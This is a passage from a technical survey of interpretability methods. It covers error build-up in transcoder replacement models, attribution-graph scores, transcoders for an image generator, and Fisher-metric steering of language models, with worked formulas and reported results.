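$$\tfrac12 \Delta^\top H \Delta = \tfrac12 a^\top H a + \tfrac12 e_2^\top H e_2 + a^\top H e_2.$$

The usual training loss for transcoders adds $\|e_1\|^2$ and $\|e_2\|^2$ but omits the last term. As with errors at different token positions, that term is positive when the two errors reinforce each other and negative when they cancel.

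The effect can be large in a deep network. Suppose 17 layers each have an error that moves the final activation by the same distance. The squared length of the total movement is about 17 times that of a single movement if the directions are unrelated, and 289 times if they are all the same. The per-layer squared errors could be identical in both cases.

The first-order formula also assumes that the same latents stay active. If $e_1$ switches some of the second transcoder's latents on or off, the actual change can be quite different from the formula's estimate.

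### Three ways to test a stack of transcoders

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested transcoders on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They used three protocols:

- In the error-propagating protocol, transcoders replace all four MLPs, and each one receives the residual stream with the earlier errors in it.
- In the clean-input protocol, transcoders again replace all four MLPs, but each one receives the activation that the original model would have produced.
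- In the single-layer protocol, a transcoder replaces one MLP at a time and the rest of the model stays as it was.

The two-layer formula shows how the protocols differ. In the table, $F_2$ is the Jacobian of the original second MLP. The numbers are for one-dimensional activations, with $e_1 = 0.1$ and both Jacobians equal to 0.5.

| Protocol | Change in the final activation | If $e_2 = -0.15$ | If $e_2 = 0.15$ |
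|---|---|---|---|
| Error-propagating | $(I + \hat F_2)\,e_1 + e_2$ | 0 | 0.30 |
| Clean-input | $e_1 + e_2$ | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Single-layer, first MLP | $(I + F_2)\,e_1$ | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Single-layer, second MLP | $e_2$ | −0.15 | 0.15 |

The total squared error is 0.0325 in both columns. In the first column, the second transcoder exactly cancels the first transcoder's error, so the pair gets a perfect score on the error-propagating test even though neither transcoder matches its MLP.

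### Transcoders trained on the output

Real transcoders behave much like this example when researchers train them on the output. Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders to minimise output KL divergence, with 8, 16 or 32 active latents. They trained separate versions under the different protocols, then tested each version under all three. These are the increases in cross-entropy for the per-layer transcoders:

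| Training protocol | Tested under the same protocol | Tested under another protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 (clean-input) |
| Single-layer | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 (all four replaced) |

A loss increase of 3 nats divides the probability of the actual next token by about 20, on average. Even the small increases are substantial for this model. After about 12% of its pretraining compute, its loss was 0.23 nats above its final value, and after 27% it was 0.13 nats above.

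Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Overall, a mismatch between training and testing made the damage 3 to 20 times as large.

The formula suggests why. Clean-input training makes $e_1 + e_2$ harmless but never gives the second transcoder an altered input, so it leaves $\hat F_2$ unconstrained. Error-propagating training makes the whole sum harmless, but the individual errors can stay large as long as they cancel. They stop canceling when the test removes the term $\hat F_2 e_1$. Bushnaq and colleagues call this a compensatory strategy. It is a measurable case of the objection that output training can produce the right answer through a different computation.

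Single-layer training prevents such cancellation, because the other MLPs are the originals and make no errors. Replacing one layer did 0.13 to 0.19 nats of damage on average, so replacing four should do about 0.52 to 0.76 nats if their errors are independent. The measured range was 0.56 to 0.99, which fits this explanation. If the lowest values in the two ranges come from the same transcoders, and the highest values do too, the combined damage was only 8% to 30% greater than the sum of the single-layer damages.

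The comparison of protocols doesn't include transcoders trained on squared error. These should behave most like the single-layer kind, since each layer's reconstruction has to match that layer's own MLP output and can't make up for errors elsewhere. They are also more consistent across random seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with different seeds and matched each latent to the most similar one in the other run. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained on squared error and 0.44 for those trained on KL divergence. For cross-layer transcoders, the averages were 0.61 and 0.35.

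### What would agreement between the protocols show?

If every transcoder computed the same function as its MLP, all three protocols would show no damage. A large disagreement between the protocols is therefore good evidence that the transcoders don't individually match their MLPs, even if the KL divergence is very low under one protocol.

Agreement between the clean-input and error-propagating scores is weaker evidence, and it is informative only when the damage is also small. For example, replacing each MLP with its average output would make the two scores identical, because a constant doesn't respond to its input, but the replacement would contain none of the MLP's computation.

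Results for Bushnaq and colleagues' own method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), do agree across protocols. VPD splits the model's weight matrices into many simple pieces that add up to the originals. A small trained network estimates which pieces matter at each token, and the model can run with the others switched off. Training uses output KL divergence, but it also switches off combinations of the supposedly unneeded pieces, some random and some chosen to be harmful, so that the remaining pieces can't rely on a single pattern of errors.

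VPD raised cross-entropy by 0.32 to 0.42 nats under all three protocols. Transcoders did better than VPD under the protocol they were trained for. For example, clean-input transcoders with 16 active latents raised cross-entropy by 0.23 nats, compared with 0.42 for VPD. In the single-layer test, VPD degraded performance roughly twice as much as the transcoders trained for that test. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as an expected consequence of faithfulness, because a model that compensates for a particular pattern of errors will do better when that pattern occurs.

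VPD's stability also has limits. When an optimiser searched for the most harmful way to switch off unneeded pieces, the KL divergence rose from 0.83 nats after 20 steps to 25 nats after 160.

### A Fisher metric for several layers

The matrix $G$ from earlier sections covers errors at one layer. For a replacement model, it has to cover the errors at all layers jointly. Let $e_l$ be the error that the transcoder at layer $l$ adds to the residual stream, and let $K_l$ be the Jacobian from that point to the final activation. Then

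$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12 \sum_{l,m} e_l^\top K_l^\top H K_m\, e_m .$$

This is the quadratic form of one large matrix with a block for each pair of layers. The blocks with $l = m$ give the damage from each layer alone, as in the single-layer protocol. The other blocks measure how errors at two layers reinforce or cancel each other. With 17 layers, there are 136 pairs of different layers. Errors at different token positions add further blocks of the same kind.

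Choosing which network the Jacobians should come from is harder. In the two-layer example, $K_1$ is $I + \hat F_2$, which contains the Jacobian of the second transcoder. The matrix then depends on the transcoders as well as the original network, so researchers would have to recompute it for every new set of transcoders.

They could use the original network's Jacobians instead if they measured each error on the input the transcoder really receives. For the second layer, this error is

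$$\tilde e_2 = \hat f_2(x_2 + e_1) - f_2(x_2 + e_1) \approx e_2 + (\hat F_2 - F_2)\,e_1 .$$

The replacement model is exactly the original model with $e_1$ and $\tilde e_2$ added to the outputs of its MLPs, so $K_1 = I + F_2$ is now correct. But finding $\tilde e_2$ requires running the replacement model, which already gives the exact KL divergence.

The simpler method of combining the original Jacobians with errors measured on clean inputs is wrong even for tiny errors, unless $\hat F_2 e_1 = F_2 e_1$.

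Only the clean-input protocol avoids the problem, because its transcoders don't respond to earlier errors. $K_l$ then includes only the original network's residual connections, attention and normalisation, so the same matrix could be used to score many sets of transcoders. However, the results above show that a good clean-input score can be very weak evidence about the working replacement model.

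A whole stack also produces larger total errors than a single SAE, which makes any local formula less reliable.

### How circuit tracing scores a replacement model

*Circuit Tracing* trains its cross-layer transcoders on squared error and then scores the assembled replacement model by its output. The simplest score is next-token agreement, the share of prompts on which the replacement model and the original have the same most likely next token. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and reached 50% agreement.

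The prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Still, this transcoder's normalised reconstruction error averaged only about 11.5% across layers, with 88 active features per token, and that was enough to change the top token half the time. The transcoders were also trained only on the original model's activations, so in the replacement model their inputs were unlike their training data.

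Next-token agreement is a coarse measure. It may stay the same when the top token's probability falls from 0.79 to 0.41, but change when a tiny shift reverses the order of two nearly tied top tokens. *Circuit Tracing* therefore also compares replacement models by output KL divergence.

Two further scores come from attribution graphs, which show how the parts of the replacement model produce one prediction on one prompt. The nodes are active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the output logits and the reconstruction errors. Each edge is the direct linear effect of one node on another, with attention patterns held fixed. To compute the scores, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge, rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to one, and multiply the edges along each path to get its influence.

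*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the share of the prompt's influence on the prediction that passes only through non-error nodes. It defines the completeness score as the share of each node's direct input that comes from non-error nodes, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the prediction more.

Suppose the only route from prompt to prediction has five steps, and 10% of the input at each step comes from an error. The completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. Longer paths therefore lower the replacement score even when each step is equally accurate.

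Shorter paths probably explain much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders. On one prompt in *Circuit Tracing*, the cross-layer and per-layer versions had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). On another prompt, the average path length was 2.3 steps for the cross-layer version and 3.7 for the per-layer one. Raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. The evidence is weak because the scores and path lengths come from different prompts, but shorter paths could account for nearly the whole gap.

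Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not match the original computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer graph collapses it into features at the first layer. The per-layer graph also contains a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. The researchers acknowledge that if the original model contains this loop, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to the model's mechanism.

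The scores also depend on how many features are active. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, a transcoder with the JumpReLU activation function had the worst squared error of the designs compared but the second-best replacement score, because it used 452 active features per token while others used 360. At the extreme, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph using every neuron of the original MLPs has no errors and scores 1.0. Transcoders should therefore be compared at equal sparsity. In the 2026 study, within the practical range of 10 to 100 active features, the public Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the model's own MLPs with most neurons switched off, but TopK transcoders didn't.

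Both graph scores partly account for the output, since an error with no path to the prediction has no influence. But they can't replace KL divergence. They use absolute values, so they miss cancellation between errors, and they hold attention patterns fixed, so they miss any damage an error does by changing what the model attends to.

### What do the error terms hide?

Attribution graphs describe the local replacement model, where the added error terms guarantee the original output on the chosen prompt.

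The error terms are fixed numbers recorded from one run of the original model. They correct the transcoders' outputs on that prompt, but not how the transcoders respond to a change. Suppose we shift the input of the second layer by a small amount $\delta$. The original MLP's output changes by $F_2\delta$, and the corrected transcoder's output changes by $\hat F_2\delta$. The error term stays the same, so the two outputs now differ by $(\hat F_2 - F_2)\,\delta$.

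A transcoder almost unavoidably responds to some input changes differently from the MLP it replaces. If it has 32 active latents and none switches on or off, it responds to changes in at most 32 independent directions. The activations in Bushnaq and colleagues' model have 768 dimensions, and a dense MLP can respond to changes in any of them.

The error terms can also contain the part of the computation a researcher most wants to explain. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of a model refusing a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show where the refusal comes from. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* notes more generally that error nodes have no labels and often carry a substantial share of the influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts.

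Researchers therefore check the graphs by perturbing features in the original model. In one test, *Circuit Tracing* removes every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measures the output KL divergence. A feature's influence in the graph predicted this divergence better than its activation strength or its direct effect on the prediction. A second test measured how removing one feature changed the activations of later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph.

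These tests are partly circular. When attention patterns are fixed, the transcoder's weights determine the direct effect of one feature on another, so an experiment will almost certainly confirm it. Indirect effects, where the second feature goes on to affect a third, are more informative.

A broader test applies the same perturbation to the local replacement model and to the original, then compares the changes at each later layer. One layer after the perturbation, the two models' changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The direction of the local model's changes gradually became less accurate, while their size was sometimes very inaccurate. The researchers suspect that the local model's fixed normalisation explains many of the errors in size.

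Next-token agreement improved with dictionary size, so the largest transcoder was the best one judged by output alone. But larger dictionaries did slightly worse at matching the direction of the response to perturbations, and clearly worse at matching its size.

### Replacing the MLPs of an image generator

Errors can also build up when a network runs several times. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for FLUX.1 schnell, which turns random noise into an image that fits a text prompt. It does this in four steps, using the same network each time. They replaced the separate text and image MLPs in each of the first 16 blocks, 32 MLPs in all, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Each transcoder's errors can therefore affect later blocks and later steps.

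They first checked whether transcoders reconstruct worse than SAEs. At three blocks, they trained both kinds with the same architecture, for text and for images. The transcoders' squared error was similar or slightly lower at the same sparsity in all six comparisons, even though only the SAEs received the MLP output that both had to reproduce. For language models, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) reported in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* that transcoder features were also easier to interpret than SAE features. Neither result concerns the output of a network with many layers replaced.

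Mazur and colleagues separately tested all 32 transcoders together, without error terms, on 512 prompts. The squared error of the individual transcoders, as a fraction of the variance, was 0.04 to 0.30 for the image MLPs and 0.001 to 0.011 for the text MLPs. With all 32 in place, the final latents (the compressed form of the image before the model decodes it into pixels) had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the original latents. In the ten pairs of images the paper shows, the layout, main shapes and style survive, while textures, small objects and sharp edges change.

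With the error terms added back, the similarity was 0.985 or higher. The setting was easier because Mazur and colleagues replaced the MLPs at only one step at a time. Even so, the score doesn't measure how good the transcoders are, because the corrected model is exact in theory and differs from the original only by rounding errors. The differences caused by these errors grow over the steps. When the MLPs were replaced at the first step, the squared difference in the final latents was about 300 times as large as when they were replaced at the last.

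The attribution graphs indicate how much of the computation is hidden in the error terms. When Mazur and colleagues traced what activates an image feature, earlier features accounted for 46% of the total and error nodes for 30%. The rest came from the model's inputs and from connections that the method drops. For text features, earlier features accounted for 84%. Some of the error share comes from cutting the graph short rather than from the transcoders.

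This model has no next-token distribution, and therefore no softmax to supply a matrix $H$, so researchers have to choose how to measure a change in the output. One option is to treat the final latents as the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The KL divergence between two outputs is then their squared distance divided by $2\sigma^2$, and the pullback metric is $G = J^\top J / \sigma^2$, where $J$ is the Jacobian from the activation to the final latents through the remaining steps.

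This metric weights all changes in the latents equally, so a slight change in texture across the whole background could count for more than the loss of a small object requested in the prompt.

A more selective option is to use a classifier. In their steering experiments, Mazur and colleagues had people and a vision-language model answer fixed questions about the images, such as whether a cat was present. A model's probabilities for the possible answers to one such question form a distribution with a Fisher matrix, which researchers could pull back to the activations. The resulting metric would give weight only to errors that affect the answer to that question.

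## Do these metrics predict and reduce the side-effects of steering?

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Mathematically, the vector is like a deliberate reconstruction error, so the pullback Fisher metric $G$ applies to it unchanged. Adding a small vector $u$ causes an output KL divergence of about $\tfrac12 u^\top G u$. But some of that divergence is the intended effect of steering, so total divergence alone can't measure side-effects.

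### Separating wanted from unwanted change

Wang and colleagues, who call their steering method FishBack, define a concept by pairs of tokens that differ in one respect, such as "run" and "runs". The concept probability is the total probability of the second token in each pair, divided by the total probability of all the paired tokens. Off-target divergence is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after steering, computed only over tokens outside these pairs, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

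A weak push usually disturbs less than a strong one, so a fair comparison needs both methods to reach the same concept probability. The table shows three possible results of steering towards "runs" with a vocabulary of four tokens:

| | "run" | "runs" | "quickly" | "slowly" | Concept probability | Off-target divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | – |
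| Result A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Result B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Result C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |

Result B is worse than A because it changes the balance between "quickly" and "slowly". In Result C, the total probability of the verbs falls from 0.8 to 0.2, which would ruin many sentences. The off-target divergence doesn't detect this change. It is zero because the other tokens keep their proportions.

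### The least disruptive step

FishBack is designed to change the concept by a set amount with as little total divergence as possible. Let $\beta$ be a direction in the final activation that distinguishes the two forms, so that $\beta^\top h$ is a score for the concept. With $q = J^\top \beta$, adding $u$ at an earlier layer changes this score by about $q^\top u$. The problem is then

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12 u^\top G u \quad \text{subject to} \quad q^\top u = r.$$

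At the minimum, $Gu$ must be parallel to $q$. Otherwise some small adjustment to $u$ would lower the divergence without changing the score. Setting $Gu = \nu q$ and choosing $\nu$ to satisfy the constraint gives

$$u^\star = \frac{r}{q^\top G^\dagger q}\, G^\dagger q, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{r^2}{2\, q^\top G^\dagger q}.$$

The pseudoinverse $G^\dagger$ divides each component of $q$ along an eigenvector of $G$ by the matching eigenvalue, and drops the components whose eigenvalue is zero. Most of the step therefore lies in directions that have little effect on the prediction as a whole. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses the same quadratic form as the penalty for steering diffusion language models, which generate text by refining it over many steps.

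Ordinary additive steering uses a fixed vector. For example, contrastive activation addition (CAA) takes the difference between the mean activations of two contrasting sets of examples, and ActAdd takes the difference between the activations of a single pair of prompts. Using these methods amounts to setting $G = I$, which penalizes every direction equally. The best step is then $r q / \|q\|^2$, which is parallel to $q$. A vector estimated from examples may not be parallel to $q$, which adds a further penalty.

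Suppose $G$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, $q$ is $(1, 1)$ in the eigenvector basis, and the score has to rise by 1. The step along $q$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, with a predicted divergence of 0.138 nats. The step with the lowest predicted divergence is about $(0.09, 0.91)$. It is longer, but its predicted divergence is 0.045 nats, about a third as large.

That threefold saving is the largest possible with these eigenvalues. The saving can't exceed $(1+\kappa)^2/4\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. There is no saving when $q$ lies along a single eigenvector, because $G^\dagger q$ is then parallel to $q$.

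### Does the least total change mean the least off-target change?

Wang and colleagues prove that the two go together when the concept is separable, meaning that every pair has the same odds between its two members. If "runs" is a quarter as likely as "run", then "walks" must be a quarter as likely as "walk". The model's prediction then splits into two independent choices, one of the form and one of the content (which verb, or which unrelated token). The total divergence splits in the same way:

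$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = m_0\, D_{\text{form}} + D_{\text{content}},$$

where $m_0$ is the original probability of all the paired tokens together. The required concept change fixes $D_{\text{form}}$, so minimising the total also minimises $D_{\text{content}}$.

The condition has to hold after steering as well as before, and real models can satisfy it only approximately. There is also a problem with the last step of the argument, because $D_{\text{content}}$ includes more than off-target divergence:

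$$D_{\text{content}} = d(m_0, m) + m_0\, D_{\text{verbs}} + (1 - m_0)\, D_{\text{off}}.$$

Here $m$ is the paired tokens' total probability after steering, $d(m_0, m)$ is the divergence due to the change in that total, and $D_{\text{verbs}}$ covers changes in which verb the model prefers. Wang and colleagues' selection rule required the paired tokens to have a combined probability of at least 0.7, so off-target divergence has a weight of at most 0.3. This conflicts with their statement that off-target divergence dominates because the paired tokens have little probability in the test contexts. Because of this low weight, a step could minimise $D_{\text{content}}$ without minimising $D_{\text{off}}$, so experiments are needed to determine whether FishBack reduces off-target divergence.

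### Results on verb forms

The experiments covered three changes of verb form: "run" to "runs", to "running" and to "ran". In each context, Wang and colleagues used every method to steer towards concept probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in up to 30 steps, and measured off-target divergence when the method reached each target. The table shows the median ratio of the other method's off-target divergence to FishBack's, with brackets giving the share of cases in which FishBack had the lower divergence. The results for the two larger models cover only their early and middle layers.

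| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| ActAdd | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
| ITI | 2.01 (80%) | 3.08 (78%) | 3.61 (88%) |
| ReFT | 2.67 (87%) | 2.20 (71%) | 1.93 (70%) |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 (81%) | 2.75 (77%) | 2.11 (75%) |
| Best of these five in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |
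| FishBack without the metric | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |

FishBack caused less off-target divergence on average than each baseline, but CAA, the simplest of the strong baselines, did better than FishBack in nearly a third of cases.

The last row is the most relevant to the metric, because this version of FishBack also recomputes $q$ at every step but moves only along $q$. On GPT-2 Small, the metric reduced off-target divergence by a factor of only 1.3, so much of the larger advantage over ActAdd and ReFT probably comes from recomputing the direction. GPT-2's eigenvalues differ by a factor of about 50 million or more, which in theory would allow a reduction by a factor of over ten million, but such an uneven metric does not make a large reduction likely.

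The step $u^\star$ can change the concept too slowly, so FishBack modifies it. Wang and colleagues fix the cosine similarity between the applied step and $q$ at 0.3 on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the larger models, and take the rest of the step from the part of $u^\star$ perpendicular to $q$. On the larger models, $u^\star$ had a median cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.87 with $q$. The applied step therefore usually turns further away from $q$ than $u^\star$ does, and the ablation tests an exaggerated version of the theoretical correction.

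Another experiment used the output-layer matrix $H$ at the intermediate layer, without the Jacobian. Compared with $G$, this raised off-target divergence by factors of 1.35 to 2.72 on GPT-2 Small and 1.41 to 3.56 on Qwen. The differences on Llama weren't significant. Cavanagh and colleagues' tests on prompts also suggested that most of the benefit of a pullback metric comes from the Jacobian.

### Deep layers and missed targets

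FishBack's advantage over the version without the metric was no longer significant about three quarters of the way through the larger models. Across all baselines, including that version, 1 of 18 comparisons was significant at Llama's layer 24 and 2 of 18 at Qwen's layer 27, compared with all 18 at the deepest GPT-2 layer tested.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a more even metric. The ratio of its largest to smallest estimated eigenvalue falls from 120,000 at Qwen's layer 6 to 2,900 at layer 27. This doesn't explain the results on Llama, where the ratio is almost the same at layer 16 (4,000) as at layer 24 (3,900), but 10 of 18 comparisons were significant at layer 16. A ratio of 3,900 would also allow a nearly thousandfold reduction.

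The direction of $q$ may matter more. At the deepest layers of both larger models, the gain was greater in contexts where $q$ pointed in more sensitive directions, with rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.62. At the deepest GPT-2 layer, a similar measure had a correlation of −0.41 with the gain, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why.

The comparisons also leave out every target that either method missed. ActAdd reached only 13% of its targets at GPT-2's layer 3, and CAA reached 67%. Dropping the failures probably makes these baselines look better, because it keeps the cases they handled best. On Qwen, FishBack also missed 25% to 32% of targets, and the version without the metric missed 64% to 77%. The 2.45 for Qwen therefore covers a minority of cases, and nobody measured the side-effects of the failed attempts.

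The concepts are also narrow. Each is a grammatical change that a single token can express, and fewer than 1% of the scanned texts passed the selection rule. Wang and colleagues argue that three concepts are enough because theory guarantees that steering along $q$ never causes less total divergence than steering with $G$. But that guarantee covers only small steps, and it doesn't establish how much FishBack would help with a concept like honesty, which affects many words over a long answer.

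### Steering towards a reward

Entesari and colleagues experiment with steering whole responses. For each prompt, their method generates a batch of responses, scores them with a reward function, and adjusts a steering vector $u_t$ at each output position $t$ to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty of $\tfrac12 \lambda \sum_t u_t^\top \bar F_t u_t$ discourages large changes in the predictions. Here $\bar F_t$ is the Fisher matrix at position $t$, averaged over unsteered responses. The method adds the vectors just before the unembedding matrix, so the penalty needs no Jacobian. It returns the best response it has found.

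The table compares it with Best-of-N, which generates the same number of responses without steering and keeps the best, and with AISP, another way of optimising steering vectors at the same point. On SHP, a set of questions from online forums, the reward comes from a model of human preferences. On MBPP+, a programming benchmark, the reward is the share of tests the code passes.

| Task | Model | Best-of-N | AISP | Fisher penalty |
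|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| | Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| MBPP+ | LFM2.5 1.2B | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

The Fisher-penalised method had the highest reward in six of the seven settings, counting one tie with Best-of-N. These scores measure the quality of the best response and don't show how much the steering disturbed the model. On SHP, the reward model that scored the responses also guided the search, so a high score could partly reflect responses that exploit its flaws.

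The theory concerns the KL divergence between whole steered and unsteered responses, $K(u)$. With $B$ for the largest singular value of the unembedding matrix and $V$ for the vocabulary size, Entesari and colleagues prove that

$$\|\nabla_{u_t} K - \bar F_t u_t\| \le 3B^3\|u_t\|^2 + \sqrt{V} B^3 \|u_t\| \sum_{s<t}\|u_s\| + B^3 \sum_{s>t}\|u_s\|^2 .$$

The terms on the right account for how the Fisher matrix changes with the current prediction, how steering affects the earlier text, and how the current token affects later text. The bound is informative only for very small vectors, and the experiments used larger ones.

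Entesari and colleagues measured the actual divergence for 100 SHP prompts with LFM2.5. They ran the steered and unsteered models on the same unsteered responses and added up the divergences at every token:

| Method | Reward | Combined length of the vectors | Total KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
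| Euclidean penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | – | – |

The Fisher penalty gave a higher reward and much less divergence than no penalty. The comparison with the Euclidean penalty, $\tfrac12\lambda\sum_t\|u_t\|^2$, is inconclusive. The Euclidean penalty led to about a fiftieth of the divergence but a reward below that of Best-of-N, so it was probably too strong for the steering to be useful. A fair test would compare the rewards after weakening the Euclidean penalty until the divergences matched.

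The averages in the table allow a rough check on whether the Fisher penalty found less disruptive directions. The divergence per 1,000 units of squared length was about 0.4 nats with either penalty and 0.7 nats without one. The Fisher penalty therefore seems to have improved on unpenalised steering, but its directions show no sign of being less disruptive than the Euclidean penalty's.

The text-quality scores don't settle the question either. Entesari and colleagues measured how much each response repeated itself and how closely its meaning matched the prompt. Their method scored about the same as Best-of-N on both measures, but they didn't report these scores for the Euclidean penalty.

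### Do SAE features have consistent effects?

Many researchers steer with the decoder direction of an SAE feature. They add the same direction in every context, so its side-effects are predictable only if later layers respond to it consistently.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how individual features affect Gemma-2-2B's logits, using three SAE designs. They removed one active feature at a time from the reconstruction in up to 64 contexts, then checked whether the resulting logit changes pointed in one direction, lay in a space of a few dimensions, or had no simple structure.

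Of the 10,632 features that were involved in recalling which country a city is in and were active in enough contexts to analyse, only 25 consistently had effects along a single direction. Between 14% and 36% of features, depending on the SAE design, had effects in a few dimensions.

Features for operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt were even less consistent. Only 3 of 239 had effects in a single direction, which makes sense because copying "apple" and copying "car" should raise different logits. Such features can still be essential. Removing nine of them together from a TopK SAE cut accuracy on a word-matching task from 100% to 18%.

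Hoang and colleagues compared changes by ordinary distance between logits, and some features might look more consistent if the distance were Fisher-weighted. They also removed features, whereas steering usually adds a direction in contexts where the feature isn't active.

How consistently a feature affects the output across contexts also depends on the model and layer. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) added feature directions to activations and measured the cosine similarity between each logit change and the feature's average logit change, ignoring sign. The similarity averaged about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, 0.5 to 0.6 in GPT-2 Small, and over 0.8 in Pythia-70M. The Pythia experiment steered just before the last layer, which left little computation that could vary between contexts.

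A side-effect that the pullback metric predicts in one context may not occur in another. FishBack avoids this problem by calculating a new step for each context, which isn't possible with a fixed steering vector.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Output measurements can also help people choose which features to steer with. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and had another language model rate the steered text. Each score was the harmonic mean of ratings for concept expression, instruction following and fluency, so a feature that ruined fluency scored badly however strongly it expressed the concept.

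They amplified each feature and measured the change in $-\log p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely next token. They then steered with features that changed this quantity a lot, in either direction. An earlier method, which they call output-score selection, instead measures how much a feature promotes the tokens associated with it. These are the average steering scores, out of 2:

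| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over output-score selection, but this is the average difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. The improvements calculated directly from the table are 41%, 37% and 13%. These may also be somewhat too high, because Wang, Hu and colleagues tested several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

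Change in token confidence is only loosely related to KL divergence. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.6 and a feature replaces it with a different token that also has 0.6, the score is zero even though the prediction has changed completely. The selection also favours features with large effects, while a method for avoiding side-effects would favour features with small effects. The results suggest that many SAE features steer badly because they hardly affect the output, which fits Olmo and colleagues' finding that fewer of their g-SAE's latents had no effect.

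The interpretability of an SAE's features only weakly predicted how well they steered. Across the 90 SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's) between average interpretability and steering score was 0.30 before selection. After selection it was 0.08, which isn't significantly different from zero.

### Does a faithful dictionary steer more cleanly?

None of these studies compares dictionaries by squared error or output KL divergence and then measures the side-effects of steering with them. Karvonen's experiments come closest. The end-to-end SAEs matched the fine-tuned ones on cross-entropy but not on RAVEL's test of whether an edit leaves related facts unchanged, so similar output fidelity doesn't guarantee similar side-effects.

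Fidelity metrics are probably only weakly linked to the side-effects of additive steering, because the SAE supplies only a direction and its reconstruction never enters the network. A dictionary could reconstruct activations badly and still contain some excellent steering directions. Fidelity matters more when people edit a feature and replace the activation with the edited reconstruction, because the whole reconstruction error then becomes a side-effect unless they add the original error back.

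Properties of individual features are better predictors of side-effects. Duan calculated statistics for 300 features in each of four models without steering, then used these statistics to predict collateral change, the number of features in a later SAE that moved noticeably under steering. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.63 with the measured values. The best single predictor in Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B was the size of the feature's direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, it was how similar the feature's decoder direction was to those of other features.

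On new text, choosing Llama features this way reduced collateral change but did not make the features' effects more consistent across contexts. The features that Duan predicted to be clean caused 0.21 units of collateral change for each unit of effect on the logits, compared with 0.28 for those predicted to be messy. For Pythia, the selection made effects more consistent but did not reduce collateral change.

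The direct effect on the logits leaves out any effect through the later layers. Duan didn't test an obvious addition, $d_i^\top G d_i$, which is the pullback length of the feature's decoder direction $d_i$.

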